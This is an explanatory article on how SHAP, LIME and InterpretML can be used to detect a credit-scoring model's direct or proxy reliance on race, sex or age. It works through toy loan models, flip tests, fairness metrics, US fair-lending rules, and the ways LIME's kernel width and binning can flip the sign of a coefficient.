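# Using SHAP, LIME and InterpretML to detect unfair reliance on sensitive features

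## What the three tools are and what reliance on a sensitive feature means

SHAP, LIME and InterpretML are open-source software packages that explain the output of predictive models. An explanation usually lists the model's inputs, each with a number for how far it raised or lowered a particular prediction. Auditors, developers and researchers use these lists to check whether a model that scores people relies on race, sex or age, or on other information that stands in for them. LIME and SHAP explain models that already exist. InterpretML includes both, but is best known for its own model, the explainable boosting machine, whose workings a person can read directly.

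### Models, features and proxies

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a forecast. For example, a bank can fit a model to its records of earlier borrowers and use it to predict whether a new applicant will repay a loan. The model's features are the facts it takes as input, such as the applicant's income, existing debt, home ownership and length of credit record. The output is a score, often an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold.

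A sensitive feature is an input that a decision should not rely on, or should rely on only with a justification. Race, sex and age are the usual examples. Whether there is a justification depends on the setting. Using age has an obvious justification in many medical models but may not have one in lending.

A proxy is a non-sensitive feature that is correlated with a sensitive one. If most members of one group own their homes and few members of another do, home ownership is a good clue to an applicant's group. A model that uses home ownership will tend to score the two groups differently, even if group membership is not one of its inputs.

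Direct reliance means that the model's output changes when the sensitive feature changes and every other input stays the same. The simplest way to look for it is a flip test, in which an auditor changes only an applicant's recorded sex or race, runs the model again and compares the two scores. Proxy reliance means that the output depends on other inputs that carry information about the sensitive feature. A flip test cannot detect it because those inputs stay the same. Many models have both kinds of reliance. The law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, though the legal and statistical terms do not match exactly.

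Deleting the sensitive feature and refitting the model ends direct reliance on it. But in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) warn that correlated proxies can then gain influence, which they call induced discrimination. The loan models below include a case where the size of this effect can be calculated.

### Black-box and transparent models, local and global explanations

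A transparent model, which InterpretML's developers call "glassbox", is one whose structure a person can read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. A black-box model is one that a person cannot read, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, mentions random forests with 1,000 trees, whose prediction is a vote or average over all the trees. Someone could print out every tree and still not know why the model turned down a given applicant.

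The distinction between the two depends partly on size. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that readers can't understand even a simple weighted sum when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, and that an expert can understand things a lay person cannot.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why one applicant scored 0.3. A global explanation describes the model's behavior over all cases, including which features matter most to the bank's scores in general. The two can differ because a feature that matters a great deal overall may play no part in one applicant's score, which may instead depend on a feature that hardly matters overall. In an audit, a person who complains of unfair treatment wants a local explanation, while a regulator usually wants to know about a whole group. Using local explanations to describe a group requires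 combining many of them.

A feature's attribution is the number an explanation method gives for that feature's contribution to one prediction. If an applicant's sex has an attribution of −0.1, then according to the method, sex lowered the score by about 0.1 relative to a reference point. LIME and SHAP use different reference points and calculate attributions differently.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin developed it at the University of Washington and published it in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the model as a black box and needs only to send it inputs and receive outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near that case.

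Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this on a program that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the program relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was a very good predictor in that collection but useless outside it. Testing accuracy on the same collection could not have exposed the problem. Detecting a model's reliance on sex or race is difficult for much the same reason, because a proxy can also improve accuracy on the available data.

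The LIME software has changed little for years, but people still use it. The newest version of the *lime* package listed on piwheels, an index of Python packages, is 0.2.0.1, from June 26, 2020. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, showed no changes to the code over the preceding year but about 217,000 downloads in a month. That figure includes automatic downloads by other software, so it is only a rough guide to the number of users.

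### SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also at the University of Washington, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) a year after LIME. The name refers to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds, and gives each feature a share. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and an average score.

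*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all express an explanation as a sum of one number per feature. It also proves that, once one has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, Shapley values are the only such numbers that satisfy three conditions Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. This gives SHAP a mathematical justification that LIME lacks, since LIME's settings are rules of thumb. However, the proof that these numbers are unique does not show whether they answer an auditor's question.

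SHAP is under active development. Version 0.54.1 was released in October 2026 on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to the package's page there, the underlying research comes mainly from Lee's laboratory and Microsoft Research. SHAP's *Release notes* for the May 2026 version list 32 first-time contributors. The package can explain any model, and it has faster routines for tree-based models, which are common with tabular data such as loan applications.

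### InterpretML and the explainable boosting machine

Unlike SHAP and LIME, InterpretML is a library of methods. Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana built it at Microsoft. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the library's purpose as bringing many explanation methods together so that users can compare them. The library includes transparent models, such as linear models and decision trees, and tools for explaining black boxes. These tools, listed in the documentation under names such as LimeTabular and ShapKernel, build on the LIME and SHAP packages. An audit report that mentions only "InterpretML" therefore does not identify which method the auditor used.

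InterpretML also includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which has no counterpart in LIME or SHAP. An EBM is itself a predictive model, which a bank would use in place of a black box. Its score is the sum of one curve per feature and a few tables for pairs of features, so the bank can plot the contribution of age, for example. The EBM is a fast version of an algorithm that Yin Lou, Caruana and two colleagues published in 2013. Nori and colleagues found its accuracy comparable to that of leading black-box methods on five datasets.

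The distinction also shows in how the software is installed. According to InterpretML's *Deployments* guide, a small package called interpret-core contains what is needed to fit and explain EBMs, and the full package, interpret, adds the black-box explainers and the other transparent models. Both are current. The newest version in piwheels' *interpret-core* listing, last updated in May 2026, was 0.7.8, from March 17, 2026. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026) also offer a version for the statistical language R in *interpret*.

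### Why auditors took them up

LIME and SHAP appeared when banks, hospitals and courts were already using models that nobody could interpret. Auditors often cannot fit a new, simpler model. Papanikou and colleagues note that models already in use often need to be assessed when it is too late or impractical to build fairness in, which leaves auditing as the remaining option. A method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs suits this situation well because the auditor does not have to understand the model's design.

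The form of the output helped too. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a medical model that relies on patients' ID numbers, which happened to be correlated with the diagnosis in the data. This would be hard to spot from the raw data and predictions, but the ID number would stand out in a list of the features behind a prediction. The same kind of list can be checked for "sex" or "race". InterpretML's project description, in Ecosyste.ms' *interpret* entry, lists detecting fairness problems as one purpose of the package, phrased as the question "Does my model discriminate?"

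A patient ID should play no part in any diagnosis, so its presence on the list of reasons is enough to show a problem with the model. Home ownership on a list of reasons for a loan decision is only weak evidence of unfairness, since it may be a sound predictor of repayment, a proxy for race, or both.

### Measuring differences between groups

Explanations describe how a model arrives at its scores. An audit also needs separate measures of the results, if only to show whether there is a disparity to explain.

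The approval gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. It can also be the difference between their approval rates, the share of each group that gets a loan, and the two versions can disagree. A model with no gap satisfies demographic parity, which is usually defined using approval rates as P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0), where Ŷ = 1 means an approval and G is the applicant's group.

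Demographic parity takes no account of who would in fact repay. Two further measures do:

- The true positive rate is the share of a group's good borrowers, those who would repay, whom the model approves. When it is the same in both groups, the model satisfies equal opportunity.
- The false positive rate is the share of a group's bad borrowers, those who would default, whom the model approves. When both this rate and the true positive rate are the same across groups, the model satisfies equalized odds.

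In lending, these rates are harder to measure than the approval gap because a bank seldom finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

### Three small loan models

Real credit models have too many features to work through by hand. Tiny models whose behavior is completely known are useful for checking whether the explanations from LIME, SHAP or an EBM are correct.

Each applicant has three features, each either 1 or 0. G is group membership, the sensitive feature, and half of the applicants belong to each group. H is home ownership. In group 1, 90% own a home, and in group 0, 10% do. R is a long credit record, which half of each group has. H is a strong proxy for G, since nine out of ten home owners belong to group 1. R by itself carries no information about G. The bank approves every applicant with a score of 0.5 or more.

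The direct model scores applicants at 0.3 + 0.2G + 0.2H. The proxy model scores them at 0.3 + 0.4H. The interaction model uses G and R, and its scores are as follows:

| | Long credit record (R = 1) | No long credit record (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Averaging the scores over each group gives the approval gaps, always taken as group 1 minus group 0:

| Model | Average score, group 1 | Average score, group 0 | Gap in average score | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 |
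|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 100% | 10% |
| Proxy | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 90% | 10% |
| Interaction | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 50% | 50% |

**The direct model** gives an average score of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68 in group 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32 in group 0. G accounts for 0.2 of the 0.36 gap and home ownership for the other 0.16, so despite its name the model has both direct and proxy reliance. A flip test changes every applicant's score by 0.2, but it changes the decision only for people who don't own a home, whose score moves between 0.3 and 0.5. Home owners are above the threshold either way. An auditor who can see only approvals and refusals would therefore see no change for half of the applicants.

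Suppose the bank now deletes G. If it only removes the term 0.2G, the gap falls to 0.16. But suppose it instead fits a new model to reproduce the old scores as closely as possible from H alone. The old model gave home owners an average score of 0.68 and other applicants 0.32, so the new formula is 0.32 + 0.36H. The weight on home ownership rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and the gap is 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288, four fifths of the original gap. This is the induced discrimination that Papanikou and colleagues describe.

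The proxy model's gap is the weight on home ownership times the difference in ownership rates, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. That is nearly as large as the direct model's gap, but a flip test finds no effect of G because G is not in the formula. Whether the model is unfair depends partly on whether home ownership predicts repayment. Suppose, for this calculation only, that 80% of home owners and 50% of other applicants would repay, whichever group they belong to.

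Out of 100 applicants in group 1, the model then approves the 90 who own homes, including 72 of the 77 good borrowers (a true positive rate of 94%) and 18 of the 23 bad ones (a false positive rate of 78%). Out of 100 applicants in group 0, it approves 10, including 8 of the 53 good borrowers (a true positive rate of 15%) and 2 of the 47 bad ones (a false positive rate of 4%). The model therefore refuses most good borrowers from group 0 but very few from group 1. A defender of the model could reply that it satisfies predictive parity, another recognized standard of fairness, because 80% of the people it approves in each group repay.

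The disagreement is an instance of a general conflict. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites the established result that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ, as they do here (77% and 53%). Calibration means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment. No explanation method can remove this conflict, so someone has to choose which standard applies.

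In the interaction model, a long credit record adds 0.4 to the score of an applicant from group 1 and subtracts 0.4 from the score of an applicant from group 0. Few lenders would want such a rule, but it is a good test case because it looks harmless in the usual summaries. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, so demographic parity holds by that measure. The average score is 0.2 higher for group 0, which looks like a modest advantage for that group.

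In the flip test, changing an applicant from group 0 to group 1 raises the score by 0.2 if the applicant has a long credit record and lowers it by 0.6 if not. The decision changes in every case. The two effects average to −0.2, the same as the gap, so a global summary that averages the effect of G hides that it raises some applicants' scores and lowers others'.

Popoola and Sheppard use the term "procedural bias" for cases where a model judges people by different criteria depending on their group. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical apart from group, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more in favor of the other. Explanations of individual scores should be useful in such cases because outcome measures will not detect the difference.

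## Choosing the question an audit should answer

People who ask whether a model is biased may be asking any of four questions: whether changing the sensitive feature changes the output, whether the model uses proxies, whether groups get different outcomes or error rates, and whether any difference is justified. A model can do well on one question and badly on another, so a correct answer to the wrong question may have no bearing on the complaint. For example, the proxy model passes every flip test but approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The interaction model approves both groups equally often, but changing an applicant's group always changes the decision.

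The choice of question also determines what to measure and what data to ask for:

| Question | Measurement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the sensitive feature change the output? | Flip test | Access to run the model on chosen inputs |
| Does the model use proxies? | How much the output depends on each other input, and how well those inputs predict group | Access to the model, and group membership for at least a sample of people |
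| Do groups get different outcomes or error rates? | Approval gap, true and false positive rates | Decisions and group membership; for error rates, also who repaid |
| Is any difference justified? | None that settles it | Repayment records, and a legal or ethical standard |

An input is a proxy only if it both influences the output and carries information about the group, so the auditor must check both. In the interaction model, the length of the credit record meets only the first condition. When a model has many features, the auditor can fit a second model that predicts group from all the inputs together, since inputs that are weak predictors individually can be a strong predictor in combination.

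Data can help decide whether using a feature is justified. If home owners repay more often than other applicants within each group, home ownership isn't only a proxy for group membership. Someone still has to judge whether a lender should use it. Papanikou and colleagues list considerations from earlier research: whether a feature reflects a voluntary choice, can be measured reliably, can be used without invading privacy, and has a causal link to the outcome. Home ownership is easy to verify, but for many people it is hardly a voluntary choice.

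### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group and has no legitimate rationale. Papanikou and colleagues equate the two with direct and indirect discrimination. A flip test provides evidence of disparate treatment, while a disparate impact case starts from a gap in outcomes and then depends on whether the practice is justified. Reliance on a proxy can be either. A bank that uses home ownership to exclude a group engages in disparate treatment, but if it uses home ownership only to predict repayment, it could face at most a disparate impact claim.

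The difference now matters more in American lending. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published in April, removed the "effects test", the agency's term for disparate impact liability, from its regulations under the act. On the agency's reading, a neutral criterion now violates the act only if it is a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on a protected trait. The rule's commentary also bars credit scoring systems from using any protected trait except age as a variable, and from counting an elderly applicant's age against them. If G stood for race, the direct model would therefore be unlawful, but the proxy model would be lawful under this act unless the bank had chosen home ownership to favor or disfavor applicants by race.

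In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Lenders still have reasons to measure gaps in outcomes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB expects that act and other state and federal laws to limit the effect of its rule change. The rule also may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

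Researchers similarly distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how someone reaches a decision, from distributive fairness, which concerns the outcomes. Flip tests and attributions provide evidence about procedure, while approval gaps and error rates provide evidence about distribution. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) objects that computer scientists often reduce procedural fairness to whether a model uses sensitive features. It cites an older account from research on organizations that also requires consistency, accuracy and a way to correct mistakes, among other things. Attributions would not show that a bank that ignores race falls short of this standard because it hears no appeals.

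### When nobody recorded the sensitive feature

Many lenders have no record of their applicants' race. US rules restrict what they may ask, and the CFPB's commentary forbids them to base credit decisions on information they may use only to test themselves. A model built without race as an input cannot rely on it directly, but it can still rely on proxies or produce different outcomes for different groups. Measuring either requires information about applicants' race. An auditor can ask a sample of applicants, or estimate each person's race from clues such as surname and address.

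Errors in these estimates can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose an auditor of the proxy model guesses the group correctly for 90% of applicants. If the mistakes are equally common among home owners and other applicants in each group, the people guessed to be in group 1 have an average score of 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.628. The others average 0.372, so the measured gap is 0.256 instead of the true 0.32. If the auditor instead guesses from home ownership, which is also right 90% of the time, the guessed groups are owners and non-owners, who score 0.7 and 0.3, and the measured gap is 0.4. To correct the result, the auditor needs to know both how often the guesses are right and whether the mistakes are related to the model's inputs.

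### How many flips are enough

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a hidden model depends on a particular feature. In its setup, the auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who truthfully returns the model's decisions and, if the two have agreed on it, an explanation of each one. The paper calls this dependence "feature sensitivity". The term applies to any input feature, so an auditor could test zip code in the same way as sex.

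A pair consists of two inputs that are identical except in the feature of interest. The pair is responsive if the model gives the two inputs different decisions. Let s be the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive. The auditor chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and wants a procedure with two guarantees:

- If s is greater than ε, the procedure reports a dependence with probability at least 1 − δ.
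- If s is 0, the procedure never reports one.

There is no guarantee when s is above 0 but at most ε, because any fixed number of tests can miss a dependence that rare.

The simplest procedure is to draw pairs at random and report a dependence as soon as one of them responds. It never raises a false alarm, since a single responsive pair is proof. The only risk is missing a dependence that exists. If more than a fraction ε of pairs respond, the chance that n random pairs all fail to is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting that equal to δ gives

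n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

Yadav and colleagues show that the number of pairs an auditor needs is of order (1/ε) log(1/δ), where ε is the share of pairs the dependence affects and δ is the chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of catching a dependence that affects 1% of pairs, the auditor needs ln(20)/0.01, or about 300 pairs, which means running the model 600 times. A 99% chance takes about 460 pairs. If the dependence affects only 0.1% of pairs, a 95% chance takes about 3,000. These numbers don't depend on the number of features or the type of model.

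The result applies only to the population from which the auditor draws the pairs. In the direct model, an auditor who tested only home owners would never see a decision change. If the auditor draws from real applicants, s is the share of applicants whose decision depends on the feature, which is usually what the auditor wants to know.

| Model | Pairs whose decision changes | Difference in approval rates |
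|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 90 percentage points |
| Proxy | 0% | 80 percentage points |
| Interaction | 100% | 0 percentage points |

A handful of pairs is enough to detect reliance on G in the models that use it. The chance that none of ten random pairs shows the direct model's reliance is about one in a thousand, and the first pair always shows the interaction model's. The flip test can't detect anything wrong with the proxy model, however many pairs are tested. The test is considerably more powerful with access to scores as well as decisions, because every pair then shows a change in the direct model.

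### When an explanation saves work

Yadav and colleagues also asked whether explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, and found that it depends on the kind of explanation. The best case is a counterfactual explanation of a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. It changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature stays the same only if its weight is zero. An auditor therefore needs only one query to determine with certainty whether the classifier uses a sensitive feature.

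Suppose an applicant from group 0 owns no home and scores 0.3. In the direct model, the nearest approved point has G = 0.5 and H = 0.5. No real applicant has G = 0.5, but the change in G proves that the model uses it. In the proxy model, the nearest approved point has H = 0.5 and G still at 0, which proves that G has no weight.

This shortcut works only if the auditor knows that the model is linear, and the interaction model is not. An applicant from group 1 with a long credit record is approved at 0.6, but would be refused if either the group or the credit record changed. Both refused neighbors are equally near, so the owner could truthfully return the one that differs only in credit record. An auditor who applied the linear rule would wrongly conclude that group has no effect.

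Anchors, a later method from LIME's developers, are less dependable. An anchor is a region around a case where the model always or nearly always gives the same decision. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, multiplying all of an applicant's feature values by the same positive number never changes the decision. An anchor that covers only such multiples is accurate but gives the auditor no new information, so in the worst case the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. Typical anchors did better in the experiments, cutting the number of queries needed to learn a model's weights by more than half on the Adult dataset, a standard test for predicting income from census records.

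Yadav and colleagues found that explanations also greatly reduced the number of queries needed to audit decision trees, where the explanation is the path a case takes through the tree. In the worst case, the auditor must explore the whole tree. But for a 188-node tree fitted to the Adult data, the auditor needed an average of 11 queries to discover that the tree used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. For a 1,030-node tree that predicted credit default, the averages were 54 and 905. These results do not carry over to LIME or SHAP, which Yadav and colleagues did not analyze and which return attributions rather than counterfactuals, regions or paths.

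### Flipped applicants who could hardly exist

Changing only a person's race or sex can create an unrealistic case. If an auditor changes a patient's recorded sex from female to male, the medical history may still include a pregnancy. In the loan data, switching a home owner from group 1 to group 0 puts them in a group where only 10% own homes. The training data contains few or no such cases, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. A changed decision still proves that the model uses the feature, but the practical harm may be small if decisions change only for combinations that never occur. An auditor should therefore check how common the flipped profiles are among real applicants.

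Deck and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Causal diagrams often show features such as occupation as effects of sex, so an analyst can hold them fixed while changing sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such features are part of what sex means socially, so changing only a person's sex may not make sense. An auditor who accepts this can still use a flip test to learn whether a model uses the recorded sex field, but the test would not show how the bank would have treated the same woman had she been a man.

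### What researchers claim for explanations

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles, all from 2016 or later, that linked explainable AI to fairness. They sorted the claims into seven types and raised objections to each:

| Claimed benefit of explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair in a general sense | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can object to a model they fully understand |
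| They let people report on unfairness | Low importance for a sensitive feature does not establish equal outcomes |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | The analysis rests on a definition of fairness that researchers often leave unstated |
| They help people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a sensitive feature leaves proxies in place and can make matters worse |
| They inform people's judgments of fairness | Explanations can mislead, by accident or by design |
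| They make decisions seem fairer | People may come to trust an unfair model |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | LIME and SHAP don't give users reliable cues about which decisions to change |

The objection about reporting is the most relevant to audits. Some researchers had treated low importance for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of demographic parity. According to Deck and colleagues, low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. The proxy model shows that it isn't sufficient, because that model doesn't use G and still has a large approval gap. Low importance isn't necessary either, because the bank could close the gap in scores by making the model rely on G. If it subtracts 0.32 from the score of every group 1 applicant, both groups average 0.34.

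Deck and colleagues also question the assumption that using a sensitive feature is always unfair. Their example is predicting college success from standardized tests. Wealthier applicants can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may not mean the same thing in different groups. A model that uses an applicant's group can adjust for this instead of applying the majority's pattern to everyone, as a model without that information would. Even if the adjustment makes the model fairer and more accurate, it might still be illegal. In American credit scoring, the ban on using race or sex as a variable would rule it out.

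"A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI" recommends that claims about explanation methods and fairness specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method supports it and who benefits. "SHAP shows that the model is fair" specifies only the method. A claim that meets the standard would be "If changing applicants' recorded sex would alter more than 1% of a bank's loan decisions, a flip test on 300 randomly chosen applicants gives the bank's compliance staff at least a 95% chance of detecting it."

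## Running LIME and reading its coefficients

LIME explains an applicant's score by fitting a simple formula to the model's scores for thousands of made-up applicants. The formula is called a surrogate, and its coefficients are LIME's attributions. The coefficients depend on how LIME generates the made-up applicants and how much weight it gives each one, so an auditor needs to know these settings before interpreting a coefficient on race or sex.

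### From one applicant to a list of coefficients

With its default settings for tabular data, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes up 5,000 artificial applicants. It draws each feature separately, so that common values in the training data come up more often.
2. It runs the model on all of them and records the scores.
3. It compares each artificial applicant with the real one, and records a 1 for every feature that matches and a 0 for every feature that doesn't.
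4. It gives each artificial applicant a weight, which falls as the number of mismatches rises.
5. It fits a weighted sum of the 1s and 0s to the scores and lists the coefficients, largest first.

Two values of a categorical feature match if they are the same category. For a numerical feature such as income, LIME divides the training data into quartiles, and two incomes match if they fall in the same quartile. The output therefore lists conditions such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000" instead of "income".

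Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an artificial applicant, z′ is the same applicant coded as 1s and 0s, f(z) is the model's score, g(z′) is the surrogate's score and π(z) is the weight. The sum measures how badly the surrogate fits the model, and errors close to the real applicant count most. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the original paper, it rules out any surrogate with more than K features. LIME chose those features with the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, then found their coefficients by least squares.

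According to LIME's documentation, the software now lists up to 10 features by default and fits them by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly toward zero. An auditor should raise the limit to cover every column, because LIME may otherwise omit a sensitive feature with a modest effect.

The weights come from a function called the kernel, which in the source file *lime tabular* works out to π = exp(−d²/2w²), where d² is the number of mismatches and w is the kernel width. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. One mismatch multiplies an artificial applicant's weight by k = exp(−1/2w²), and two mismatches multiply it by k². As the kernel widens, k rises from near 0, where only near-copies of the applicant count, to near 1, where all the artificial applicants count about equally. The loan data has three columns, so the default width is 1.30 and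 k is 0.74.

Explaining one score with LIME takes 5,000 runs of the model, compared with two for a flip test. This is usually fast enough. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. LIME also ranks all the other features, so the auditor can look for proxies among them.

### Words in a text

LIME handles text in much the same way, with words as the features. It makes altered copies of a document by deleting random words. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the words with a placeholder such as "UNK" instead. A word's coefficient is roughly how much the score drops when the word is missing. LIME highlights the words with the largest coefficients and colors them by the class they favor. In the newsgroup example, green words counted toward Christianity and magenta words toward atheism.

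An auditor checking a program that screens job applications would look for highlighted words such as "she" or the name of a women's college. This works only if the model reacts to particular words. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an image model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro, which LIME cannot explain because no single patch of the picture is responsible. A model that inferred an applicant's sex from writing style would pose the same problem.

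### The direct and proxy models

Suppose an applicant is a home owner from group 1 with a long credit record, so all of their features equal 1. The direct model's score is 0.3, plus 0.2 if G matches this applicant's value and another 0.2 if H does. A weighted sum can reproduce this rule exactly, so LIME gives G and H coefficients of 0.2 and R a coefficient of 0. The kernel width makes no difference, and repeat runs give almost identical results.

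A coefficient's sign refers to the applicant's own value of the feature. For an applicant from group 0, LIME lists the condition "G = 0" with a coefficient of −0.2. The same rule therefore appears with opposite signs in the two groups.

For the proxy model, H gets 0.4 and G gets 0. The zero is correct because the model doesn't use G directly, but the coefficients don't show that home ownership is a proxy. LIME draws G and H separately, which removes the correlation between them. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's default software gives a feature the model doesn't use a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME shows the auditor that the model relies on home ownership, but the auditor needs other data to learn that most home owners belong to group 1.

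LIME can also detect reliance that a flip test on the same person misses. Suppose the auditor sees only the direct model's decisions, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The bank approves this applicant in either group, so flipping G doesn't change the decision. But among the artificial applicants who don't own a home, group membership decides the outcome, and LIME gives G a coefficient of about 0.43 at the default width.

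### A sign that depends on the kernel width

The interaction model scores this applicant at 0.6. Its score depends only on G and R, so the artificial applicants fall into four types, which LIME draws equally often. The weights below leave out home ownership, which doesn't affect the result.

| Artificial applicant | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, same credit record | 0.6 | 1 |
| Other group, same credit record | 0.4 | k |
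| Same group, other credit record | 0.2 | k |
| Other group, other credit record | 0.8 | k² |

As in the flip test, being in group 1 raises the score by 0.2 with a long credit record and lowers it by 0.6 without one. The surrogate has only one coefficient for G, so the best it can do is average the two effects, with weights of 1 and k:

(0.2 − 0.6k)/(1 + k) = 0.2 − 0.8k/(1 + k).

The coefficient is close to +0.2 when the kernel is narrow, zero when k = 1/3 and −0.2 when the kernel is flat. In the table, R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

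| Kernel width | k | Coefficient on G | R² | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.04 | +0.17 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.74 | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Moving this applicant from group 1 to group 0 would lower their score from 0.6 to 0.4, and they would lose the loan. Yet at the default kernel width, LIME reports that belonging to group 1 lowers their score by 0.14. The negative coefficient fairly describes the model's average behavior, but someone who asks why they were approved or refused wants to know about their own case.

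The default width also depends on columns that the model ignores. If the auditor leaves home ownership out of the table, the width falls to 1.06 and the coefficient becomes −0.11. With 20 columns, the coefficient would be −0.19, almost the same as with no weighting, so LIME's default explanations are not very local on a dataset of ordinary size.

LIME coefficients can change sign with real data too. For *Regional Explanations* (2026), Amoukou and Brunel fitted a random forest to German credit data, with 1,000 people and 20 features, and computed LIME coefficients with two kernel widths. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw a sign change, in a model of wine quality. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory, partly because very narrow kernels make the weights so small that the ridge penalty pulls coefficients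 toward zero. Their advice is sound for getting stable coefficients, but in the interaction model the stable coefficient has the wrong sign for this applicant.

An auditor can check whether a conclusion depends on the width by repeating the explanation over a range of widths, for example from a quarter of the default to four times the default. If the coefficient on a sensitive feature changes sign within that range, the auditor should not report a direction from LIME alone. A flip test shows what the model does for that applicant.

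### Quartiles that hide or reverse an effect

Dividing numerical features into quartiles makes explanations easier to read but discards information. Garreau and von Luxburg show that two cases whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This holds even if the bank approves one applicant and refuses the other.

They also derive that, when the model is a plain weighted sum, the coefficient equals the feature's weight in the model times the difference between the feature's average value in the applicant's own bin and its average across the other bins. The result can be surprising for applicants near the middle of the range.

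Suppose a model subtracts 0.01 from the score for each year of age, and the ages in the training data are spread evenly from 20 to 70. The quartile boundaries are then 32.5, 45 and 57.5. A 46-year-old's quartile has an average age of about 51, compared with 43 across the other quartiles, so the coefficient is −0.08. For a 44-year-old, the averages are about 39 and 47, so the coefficient is +0.08. The model penalizes age identically for both applicants, but in the explanations age appears to hurt one and help the other.

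With five bins instead of four, everyone from 40 to 50 would get a coefficient of zero, because the average across the other bins equals the average in their own. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this in an experiment with a ten-feature linear model, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero for a case in the middle of the data. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, they found that coefficients could also drop to zero at certain kernel widths. The default software does not have this kernel-width problem for linear models.

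Binning also affects the weights. An income just across a quartile boundary and an income ten times as high both count as one mismatch. As a result, LIME can give a feature a large coefficient when the model's output is constant near the applicant but changes far away.

An auditor can check for these problems by running LIME again with deciles, or with binning turned off. Without binning, the coefficient is the change in score per standard deviation of the feature. LIME also centers its artificial values on the average of the training data by default when binning is off, so the auditor should turn on the option to sample around the applicant instead.

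### Variation between runs

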